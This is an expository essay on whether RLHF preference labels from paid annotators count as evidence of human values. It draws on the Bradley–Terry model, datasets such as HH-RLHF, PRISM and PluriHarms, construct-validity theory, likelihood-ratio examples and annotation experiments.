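# Can crowdsourced preference labels count as evidence about what people value?

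## How preference labels are made and what is claimed for them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' output. Developers of AI assistants use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can compare two answers and say which is better. The people who make these judgments, called annotators, are usually paid. A preference label is a record that one annotator picked one answer over another or gave an answer a score.

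Developers and researchers often describe collections of such labels as data on "human preferences", and sometimes on "human values". A preference is a person's ranking of two options, all things considered. A value is something the person considers good or important on reflection, and would give as a reason for that ranking. A label records only what someone selected on a screen, usually for pay, and how much it reveals about that person depends on how they came to select it.

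### From a click to a trained assistant

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which answer annotators would pick. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

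*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this process at the AI company Anthropic. In an example adapted from the paper's instructions to annotators, an annotator types a question into a chat window about how to introduce a new dog to the household's cat. One answer recommends feeding the animals side by side at every meal and cites a statistic about pet owners. The other recommends introducing them slowly and giving each animal a separate space to retreat to. The annotator has to pick the more helpful and honest answer, and chooses the second because the first gives bad advice and its statistic is invented.

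The interface lets annotators mark how strong their preference is, but Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons marked with the weakest strength and gave the rest equal weight. The training label therefore consists of the conversation so far, a chosen answer and a rejected one. It does not record how strong the preference was or whether the annotator cared about the pets, the false statistic or the tone. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and that all the answers shown may be wrong.

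The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. It is trained to give chosen answers higher numbers than rejected ones. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected labels for OpenAI's InstructGPT models faster by having annotators rank four to nine answers at a time, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

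In the last step, the assistant writes answers to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The assistant is thus trained to maximise the reward model's prediction of what annotators would click. Bai and colleagues found such predictions well calibrated on material like the training data, especially for helpfulness, but saw significant failures once training pushed the scores much higher.

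### The Bradley–Terry model

The step from picks to scores rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the slow-introduction answer has a score of 1.5 and the side-by-side answer a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that annotators will pick the first answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 times in 100. The prediction would be 50 if the scores were equal and 88 if the first were higher by 2. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73, because only the difference matters. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by their own annotators averaged zero.

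Training works in the other direction, inferring scores from picks. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's pick. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first answer and 1.31 if they picked the second. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the average penalty small over many thousands of pairs.

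Anyone who uses the formula assumes that each answer has one stable score and that picks vary around it only through random error. If people pick A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they will pick A over C 88% of the time, but real annotators may not. The formula also gives the same fitted difference, 1, whether a 73–27 split comes from annotators who all lean towards A and sometimes waver, or from a firm majority who always want A and a firm minority who always want B, perhaps on principle. Repeated labels from the same people could distinguish the two cases, but Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money.

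### Four datasets

Bai and colleagues collected Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which "HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless". The annotators were US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and freelancers from Upwork. Early on, roughly 20 prolific workers supplied about 80% of the data. The demographic survey lists 115 general workers and 28 from a select group. In one task, annotators held open-ended conversations and picked the more helpful and honest answer at each turn, which produced about 118,000 comparisons. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful output and picked the *more harmful* answer, which produced about 44,000. Trainers must therefore reverse the labels from the second task before treating them as preferences for harmlessness.

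Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person first answered a survey about their own values and what they wanted from an AI model. The researchers then asked each person to hold six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to the participant and two on something controversial. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant did not see. Participants spent 70 minutes on the task on average and were paid £9 an hour. The study collected 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored answers.

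For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 US-based Prolific workers $15 an hour to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, using their own values and judgment. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. The researchers deliberately favoured borderline prompts, where they expected people to disagree. *PluriHarms* is not strictly a preference dataset, because the workers rated users' requests and never saw an AI answer.

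Since every PluriHarms annotator rated every prompt, other researchers can check whether each person's ratings are consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports this check for seven pairs of prompts, some equivalent and some not. Of 673 individual response patterns, 45.3% were consistent, 43.1% marginal and 11.6% inconsistent. The two prompts in an equivalent pair about a nuclear reactor had average harm ratings of 79.6 and 64.7.

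Meta's 2025 Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, according to the February 2026 revision of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators picked one answer out of four and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. For the first turn of each conversation, a model wrote three of the four answers together, instructed to make them represent diverse values. The researchers did this because answers drawn independently tend to be similar, and annotators cannot choose an answer they are not offered. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons.

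### How often annotators agree

The best-known agreement rates are from 2022 and apply to the models, annotators and instructions of that time. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group, whose labels were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their annotators on about 320 examples, which they called poor.

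Two annotators choosing between two answers by coin flip would agree 50% of the time. Higher rates are hard to interpret because different patterns of labeling can produce the same rate. An agreement rate of 72.6% would arise if annotators were unanimous on 45% of pairs and flipped coins on the rest, or if every pair were equally hard and each annotator independently picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time. In the first case, more than half the labels would carry no information about what anyone prefers, while in the second every label would carry some.

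OpenAI screened its training annotators, partly for agreement with its researchers, yet the annotators in the unscreened second group agreed with each other more than the screened ones did. Anthropic chose its regular annotators mainly for the quality of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement. When Bai and colleagues had annotators review each other's work, those who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores. Low agreement can therefore reflect harder questions as well as careless work.

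### What developers and researchers claim for the labels

Researchers often make both bold and modest claims about the same preference labels. Bai and colleagues headed a summary of their results "Alignment with Human Values Has Many Benefits". Earlier, in their method section, they explained that they did not aim to define helpfulness or harmlessness, and "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". The heading therefore uses "human values" to refer to a fairly small paid group's working interpretations of those two concepts.

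Ouyang and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that their procedure used "human preferences as a reward signal", but specified that these were the preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". They also named influences other than the annotators' own views. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases, the annotators were paid, and OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts.

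Researchers disagree about what kind of preference the labels record. Ouyang and colleagues called their labels "stated preferences", a term for what people say they prefer. Kirk and colleagues used "contextual preference" for ratings of AI answers, avoiding "revealed preference" because economists use that term for something inferred from choices under particular assumptions.

Lambert's *Lecture 8* traces the idea of preference in RLHF to utility theory. In 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, a single numerical scale can represent them, and the person's rational choices maximise the expected value on that scale. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Reinforcement learning contributed a different number, the reward, which is fixed in advance in a game or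 control problem. RLHF combined the two ideas by estimating a reward from people's comparisons. Lambert objects that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for preference labels, since preferences shift over time, depend on framing and have several dimensions.

The purpose of the labels has changed as well. According to Lambert, researchers in AI alignment turned to preferences to pursue complicated objectives such as "human values", but RLHF has since drifted in practice towards making models effective. The 2026 textbook describes preference training as largely a matter of style and subtle, hard-to-quantify preferences. Companies now also buy preference tests. Arena, which runs a public site where people compare models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, some eight months after it began selling such tests to businesses. A label can be good evidence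 of which answer customers prefer even if it is not evidence of anything they would call a value.

### Human labels among other training signals

Human labels are now one of several sources of training signal. Lambert's textbook lists three main methods for training a model after its initial training on text: imitation of example answers, preference training (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. In preference training, another AI model may choose between answers in place of a person. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* (2026) that the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest models is unknown. Cost is one reason to avoid human labels. Lambert gives a contract of about $500,000 as an example of a smaller purchase, and reports that many teams new to RLHF rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward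 models.

Developers can also use programs to build preference pairs without anyone comparing answers. They can mark a correct solution as "chosen" and an incorrect one as "rejected". They can also ask a model for two poems, giving it a rule about first letters for only one of them, and mark the poem that follows the rule as "chosen". The resulting file looks the same as one full of human judgments, so an outsider needs to know how the developer produced the pairs to tell them apart. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

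## What would make a label evidence about a value

Nobody can observe a value directly, so treating a preference label as evidence of one requires an inference. Psychologists face the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence. They call such things "constructs" and have worked out what a researcher must show before treating a test score as a measurement of one.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a measurement as a measure of its construct. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should check before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) using an imaginary test called X.

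Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict sweating, but not for one who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Cronbach and Meehl then imagined that X also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition.

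Preference labels have the same two uses. A company can use them to predict which answer annotators will pick, and check its predictions against new picks. If it describes the labels as data on human values, it is making a claim like the one about anxiety, and it has to rule out other explanations of the picks.

According to Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and observable things. Someone who values frankness, for instance, should ask friends for blunt criticism more often than other people. Researchers who assume different networks will disagree about the evidence. If one psychologist counts repressed hostility as aggressiveness and another counts only open assault, the same findings may convince the first that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the second that it does not. Bai and colleagues left room for this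 kind of disagreement by letting crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant.

Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation of the data. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, applied the principle to any method of recording consistent behaviour, which would include clicks on a preferred answer. Messick described two main threats to validity. A measurement can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or it can pick up something irrelevant, as when a science test is so hard to read that it partly measures reading. Labels meant to show whether people value frankness would be too narrow if every question concerned restaurants, and would pick up something irrelevant if the frank answers were usually shorter and annotators liked short answers.

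Both problems affect every measurement to some extent, which is why Messick (1990) called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none" in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*.

### Reliable measurements can be wrong

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies both concepts to machine learning, and one of its examples shows how a measurement can be consistent but wrong. US healthcare providers use software to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Many of these programs use the cost of care to estimate need, on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Costs are easy to measure consistently, since adding up the same bills again gives the same total. But costs depend on access to care as well as on health, and Black patients had much lower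 past costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one program that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, Black patients made up only 18% of those chosen for extra care, although racial disparities in health gave reason to expect a higher share.

Averaging many labels would not correct a systematic error. If repeated ruler measurements of a person's height are too high as often as they are too low, their average approaches the true height. But Jacobs and Wallach cite research showing that both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, and that men do so more often and by more, so the average of thousands of profiles would still be too high. Random error reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction to language models that judge other models' output.

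Poor reliability can also show that a measurement is bad. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

Cronbach and Meehl noted that whether high consistency supports a measure depends on the theory of the construct. Older children generally do better on intelligence tests, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because it would be measuring little except age. The same applies to agreement between annotators. If people differ in how much they value frankness, they should sometimes disagree about a frank answer. Near-perfect agreement would suggest that they were following a common rule or that one answer was plainly better.

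An annotator can also give consistent ratings while judging the wrong thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, who reported the PluriHarms consistency check in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may repeat their own ratings every time, so no consistency test would reveal that they are judging different things.

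### Kinds of support

Suppose a researcher claims that a set of labels shows which annotators value frankness over reassurance. Content evidence would come from the pairs of answers, which should cover the range of situations in which frankness and reassurance conflict, such as bad medical news and criticism of someone's work. The answers in each pair should differ mainly in frankness. Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether the scoring method matches the structure of the construct. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, which would be a poor match if annotators weigh frankness against reassurance differently.

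Convergent evidence is a correlation with other measurements of the same construct. For example, annotators who pick frank answers should tend to say in a survey that they want frank advice. Such correlations can mislead if both measurements have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. It counts a new arrest as reoffending, so its scores would probably correlate with those of other programs that rely on arrests. None of these programs would account for false arrests or crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, two groups of annotators who follow the same instructions could agree without sharing a value.

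Discriminant evidence shows that a measurement does not track things it should be independent of. For example, a researcher might check that raters don't choose frank answers simply because they prefer short ones. In the healthcare case, the low share of Black patients was a warning sign that led Obermeyer and colleagues to discover that costs reflected access to care.

Predictive evidence links the measurement to something that played no part in producing it. For example, annotators who pick frank answers might also hire the blunter of two editors for their own writing. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from the usual test in machine learning, which is whether a model can predict new data of the same kind. If a reward model correctly predicts labels it was not trained on, we learn only that the labels are predictable, which may be because annotators share a value or because they all dislike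 long answers.

Researchers can also study how people arrive at their answers. Messick suggested asking them to think aloud, recording their eye movements or timing their responses. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of a mathematics test on which many errors come from misreading the questions, so a low score does not show poor mathematical ability. Written explanations, like those in the Community Alignment dataset, can provide similar evidence about preference labels. An explanation that an answer "doesn't sugar-coat things" supports the frankness interpretation more than one that mentions the formatting.

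Experiments can test an interpretation more directly. Cronbach and Meehl cited studies in which researchers told some people to answer truthfully and others to make themselves look good to an employer. If the instructions change the scores a great deal, the scores are a poor guide to how a person typically behaves. A researcher could run the same experiment on annotators by having them compare the same answers under different instructions.

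Messick did not require a particular kind of evidence, but the evidence as a whole had to support the interpretation and count against plausible alternatives. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that developers of AI assistants have yet to make that case. They compared RLHF with survey research, using OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, and concluded that current practice falls short of established standards for construct validity.

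### How much one label can show

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference. Doctors can judge a screening test by this ratio, dividing the share of sick patients who test positive by the share of healthy patients who do.

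Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether a first novel is ready to send to publishers. One answer lists the chapters that drag, and the other praises the effort and wishes the user luck. If annotators who value frankness over reassurance pick the frank answer 80% of the time, and other annotators pick it 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a frank pick is 0.80/0.30, or about 2.67.

A researcher multiplies the ratio by the odds that the hypothesis was true before the pick. If there was a 50% chance that the annotator valued frankness, the odds were 1 to 1. A frank pick raises them to 2.67 to 1, which is a probability of 2.67/3.67, or 73%. A pick of the reassuring answer has a ratio of 0.20/0.70, or 0.29, and would lower the probability from 50% to 22%. If only 10% of annotators value frankness, the starting probability is 10%, and a frank pick raises it to only 23%.

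Now suppose annotators flip a coin on 40% of their picks. Those who value frankness will pick the frank answer 68% of the time (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%), and the others 38% of the time. The ratio of these rates falls to 1.79, and the probability that an annotator who picks the frank answer values frankness falls to 64%. If the instructions instead lead both groups to pick the frank answer equally often, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. The label is then no evidence about whether the annotator values frankness, though it may still show whether the annotator followed the instructions.

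The table below includes two more cases. In one, the frank answer is longer, and 40% of the time annotators pick the longer answer without considering anything else. In the other, the frank answer is also better informed, so people who do not especially value frankness often pick it anyway.

| Situation | Frank picks by people who value frankness | Frank picks by others | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a frank pick, starting from 50% |
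|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks as first described | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 73% |
| 40% of picks are coin flips | 68% | 38% | 1.79 | 64% |
| 40% of picks go to the longer answer, which is the frank one | 88% | 58% | 1.52 | 60% |
| The frank answer is also better informed | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 53% |
| Instructions make both groups pick alike | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 50% |

The effect of length depends on which answer is longer. If the reassuring answer were longer, choosing the frank answer would keep its ratio of 2.67, because nobody who chose by length would have picked it. Choosing the reassuring one would become weaker evidence.

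Collecting more labels helps when some picks are coin flips. Suppose an annotator picks the frank answer in five separate pairs, and the picks are independent given the annotator's values. The researcher can then multiply the five ratios. Even if 40% of picks are coin flips, the combined ratio is about 18, which raises a probability of 50% to 95%. More labels do not help if the instructions have made everyone pick alike, because each pick then has a ratio of 1, and so does any number of picks combined. A researcher who did not know about the instructions and assumed a ratio of 2.67 per pick would become 99% confident after five picks that contained no evidence.

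These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate them, a researcher would need an independent way to tell which annotators value frankness, and would have to show that this second measurement was also valid. The PRISM dataset is a place to start, because Kirk and colleagues surveyed participants about their values before asking them to rate answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* uses the likelihood ratio as a measure of how strong evidence is. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who had championed this idea in 1965, later doubted that the same ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) accepts this criticism but argues that statisticians can correct for it by calibrating the ratio.

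Another objection, from *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), is that anyone who tries enough hypotheses can find one that fits the data very well. After seeing a set of labels, a researcher could always make up a value that would have predicted every pick. The researcher could guard against this by naming the value and the picks it predicts before looking at the labels.

### The premises between a label and a value

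Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions in the standard use of RLHF. People have preferences about the answers, the annotation task captures those preferences, and combining the labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Claims about what people value need a longer chain of premises:

1. The label gives the annotator's own judgment.
2. A choice of this kind reveals a preference.
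3. The annotator had a settled preference to report.
4. Effort and surface features did not decide the choice.
5. The preference identifies a value.
6. The annotators stand for the people the claim is about.

Each premise could fail in the example of the novel. An annotator may pick the frank answer because the company's guidelines favour criticism. Another may dislike both answers and pick one only because the task requires it. Someone who has never thought about how to advise a novelist may form a view on the spot, and someone in a hurry may judge the answers by length. An annotator who does prefer the frank answer may prefer it because they value honesty or because they find praise tedious. Online freelancers may also value frankness more than the assistant's users do.

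A premise often fails for some labels and holds for others, which weakens the evidence without destroying it. When annotators flipped coins on 40% of their picks, the gap between the two groups shrank from 50 percentage points to 30, but people who valued frankness still picked the frank answer more often. Small failures can add up. If each of the first four premises holds for 90% of labels, independently of the others, all four hold for only 66%. If the remaining picks are no better than coin flips, the ratio of the two groups' rates of picking the frank answer falls from 2.67 to 1.89.

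A label gives no evidence about a value if people who hold that value and people who don't are equally likely to pick each answer. Instructions can cause this across a whole dataset. It can also happen in a single comparison when one answer is so poor that everybody rejects it.

Someone who misunderstands the annotators' task can even draw the opposite conclusion from their labels. Anyone who forgot to reverse the "more harmful" picks in the HH-RLHF dataset would conclude that the annotators liked harmful answers, however careful and consistent the annotators had been.

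If annotators differ from the wider public, their labels can still be good evidence about what the annotators value, but they are weaker evidence about everyone else. How much weaker depends on how much the two groups differ on the value in question. A sample that is unrepresentative in age or income can still give a roughly accurate estimate of how much the public values frankness, if valuing frankness has little to do with either.

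A failed prediction about labels does not alone show which premise is wrong. Suppose that annotators who pick frank answers are no more likely than others to say in a survey that they want frank advice. They may have picked those answers because they were following instructions, because they were rushing, or for some other reason. The survey may also measure the value poorly. Cronbach and Meehl warned that after a failed prediction "any link in the chain may be wrong", so researchers have to test the links separately.

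## Whose judgment the instructions ask for

A label can be evidence about an annotator's values only if it records the annotator's own judgment. Annotators often have reason to give someone else's. A company may tell them to apply its policy or to guess what most users would like, or it may leave them to work out whose standard to use. An annotator who would want frank advice about a novel may then be doing the job correctly by picking the reassuring answer.

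### Opinions and rules

Annotators give their own view under descriptive instructions and apply someone else's rule under prescriptive ones. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* for language tasks on which people reasonably disagree, such as recognising hate speech. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while an engineer building software to enforce a social media company's policy needs prescriptive ones.

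Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind of instruction better. They object to instructions that leave open whose judgment annotators should give, because the resulting labels are neither a survey of people's beliefs nor a consistent application of one belief.

If annotators disagree about whether a post breaks a written rule, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear. If they are asked whether they personally find a post hateful, they may disagree because they hold different views or because some of them made mistakes, and it is hard to tell which from the labels.

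To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, with only a short definition of hate speech.

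| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when annotators agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The descriptive group's kappa is low because its annotators used one of the two labels much more often than the other, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. Their actual agreement was only a fifth of the way from 67% to 100%.

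Röttger and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so the prescriptive group probably did not start with much more uniform opinions about hate speech. The guidelines produced the extra agreement. Mentioning "criteria" was not enough to produce it, because the control group agreed no more than the descriptive group did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance tend to apply their own views.

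That is mildly encouraging for datasets such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, whose annotators interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. But the experiment was about hate speech, on which many people already have opinions. Someone comparing two answers about spreadsheets may be more likely to guess what the company wants.

### Three roles for annotators

Knowing that annotators gave their own views does not settle what a developer may do with them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play:

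- **Extension.** Annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every answer. They try to answer as the designers would, and the designers have no reason not to overrule them when they get it wrong.
- **Evidence.** Annotators tell the designers something the designers could not simply decide for themselves. It may be a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or it may be what a community believes or prefers.
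- **Authority.** Annotators help decide how the system should behave, as a small legislature would. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it mistaken.

Coyne does not think a lone annotator has any such authority. A group might gain it if it were random or representative and if the designers had agreed to defer to it. Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels.

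| Role | Whom to recruit | Sample question | Quality check | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Agreement with the designers' own answers or with other annotators | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Is this harmful given what you know?" | Agreement with other annotators | A single verdict is usually enough |
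| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative group, or people sensitive to the community's preferences | "Would the community find this offensive?" | Neither kind of agreement | Record the share of annotators giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither kind of agreement | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

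Whether labels show what people value is directly at issue only when annotators serve as evidence of a community's beliefs or preferences. Annotators in the extension role apply the designers' judgment, so if they do this perfectly, their labels reflect the designers' values. Labels about a medicine's dose reflect what annotators know.

Under the authority model, a label works like a vote. An election can bind a government without measuring the voters' values accurately, and the same could be true of a representative panel of annotators. But a company that described the panel's decisions as "what people value" would need evidence that the decisions reflect people's values.

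Labels that are good evidence about a community may not be evidence about the annotator. The sample question about what the community would find offensive calls for a prediction, which someone who is never offended could make well.

Annotators can combine some roles. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. If designers also want their system to follow the community's standards, annotators who extend the designers' judgment should try to track those standards. But developers cannot coherently remove annotators for disagreeing with the designers and claim that the annotators have independent authority.

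### What developers have asked for

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT fit the extension role closely. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning those of the researchers and, by proxy, of OpenAI. Coyne points to how the researchers hired labelers as further evidence. They compared candidates' rankings of answers with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff, and graded answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts.

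OpenAI's process was not consistent about whose judgment annotators should use. OpenAI had candidates assess their own ability to recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which matters more if annotators are supposed to know something the designers don't. It also told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could read these words as referring to OpenAI's policy, their own standards or the public's. Coyne expects such instructions to produce a mixture of all three and suggests that this may partly explain why annotators in RLHF often disagree.

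Meta's annotators for the Llama 2 models, released in 2023, followed company guidelines, so their labels are prescriptive too. Anthropic relied more on annotators' own judgment for its HH-RLHF dataset. Coyne classifies these annotators as sources of evidence, partly because Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". But Anthropic's researchers also discussed hard cases with annotators on Slack, which Coyne thinks diluted the annotators' independent judgment, though perhaps unavoidably.

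The Community Alignment dataset and PluriHarms are among the clearest descriptive cases. Zhang and colleagues asked Community Alignment annotators for their individual opinions, and Li and colleagues told PluriHarms raters to use their own values. Researchers using these datasets can at least start by assuming that annotators were trying to report their own judgment.

Some instructions explicitly exclude the values an outsider might hope to find in the labels. The rating guide in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) calls for helpfulness to be scored from 0 to 3 without considering safety or "moral responsibility". A detailed answer to a dangerous request can therefore earn a high score from someone who thinks no assistant should give it, while an answer that warns of the danger but lacks detail gets 0.

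D'Alonzo and colleagues describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. Developers collect and combine people's judgments, as in a survey, and the result determines what a system may output, as in content moderation. This helps explain why the instructions are so often mixed. Telling respondents what a good answer is and then dropping those who disagree would ruin a survey, but doing the same with new moderators would be proper training.

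According to D'Alonzo and colleagues, developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge disagreements. The remaining labels reflect a narrow set of norms, which outsiders find hard to examine because they are embedded in the trained system. D'Alonzo and colleagues also fault developers for not properly defining the population whose preferences they measure, and for disclosing too little for outsiders to judge whether a system serves people with different values.

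Coyne warns that a company could benefit from this confusion. If it presents its labels as the judgment of experts or the public while keeping control of the standard, some of the responsibility for harmful outputs may appear to pass to the annotators. Confusion can also arise without that motive when other developers reuse a dataset. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, reports that developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models. Anyone reading its labels as human preferences has to check the original paper to learn what the annotators had agreed to judge.

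### Experiments on wording, training and role

Labels can change even when people's goals stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Players steered a vehicle across a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining points for collecting coins and reaching a destination. The researchers taught everyone the scoring, then showed them pairs of short paths and asked which they preferred.

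One sensible way to compare such paths is to add up the points the vehicle collects along each. Another is to ask how far each departs from the best possible play. A detour to pick up a coin may earn more points so far but take the vehicle away from a much larger reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten people to use each standard and compared them with ten people who received no such training. Both kinds of training moved choices significantly towards the standard taught. In another experiment, with groups of about 40, the researchers showed one of the two numbers beside each path without telling people to use it. That also moved choices significantly.

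Changing only the question had smaller effects. The researchers asked nine people "Which path do you prefer?", nine others which path had "better immediate outcomes" and nine more which reflected "better decision-making". Only the question about immediate outcomes moved people statistically significantly towards the standard the researchers intended. In a later version of the game, with tunnels that led to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards a standard the researchers had not intended.

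Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see such influence as useful, since a learning algorithm can recover people's goals more accurately if people choose in the way the algorithm assumes. Accuracy improved in most of their experiments. But the same influence is a source of error for someone who infers goals from the labels without knowing how people were trained or what question they were asked. The groups were small and the game had a known score, so the results do not show how large the effect would be when people compare an assistant's answers.

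A larger experiment shows that people answer differently when they judge facts than when they judge whether something breaks a rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs and a code for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 people judge every item in each condition.

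In the factual condition, people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person reported at least one of the three features. In the other condition, people saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments.

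Differences in opinion about what counts as "high sugar" cannot explain the gap, since they should affect both conditions equally. The gap also remained when the researchers told people in the factual condition about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to a verdict, because a wrong accusation could harm someone.

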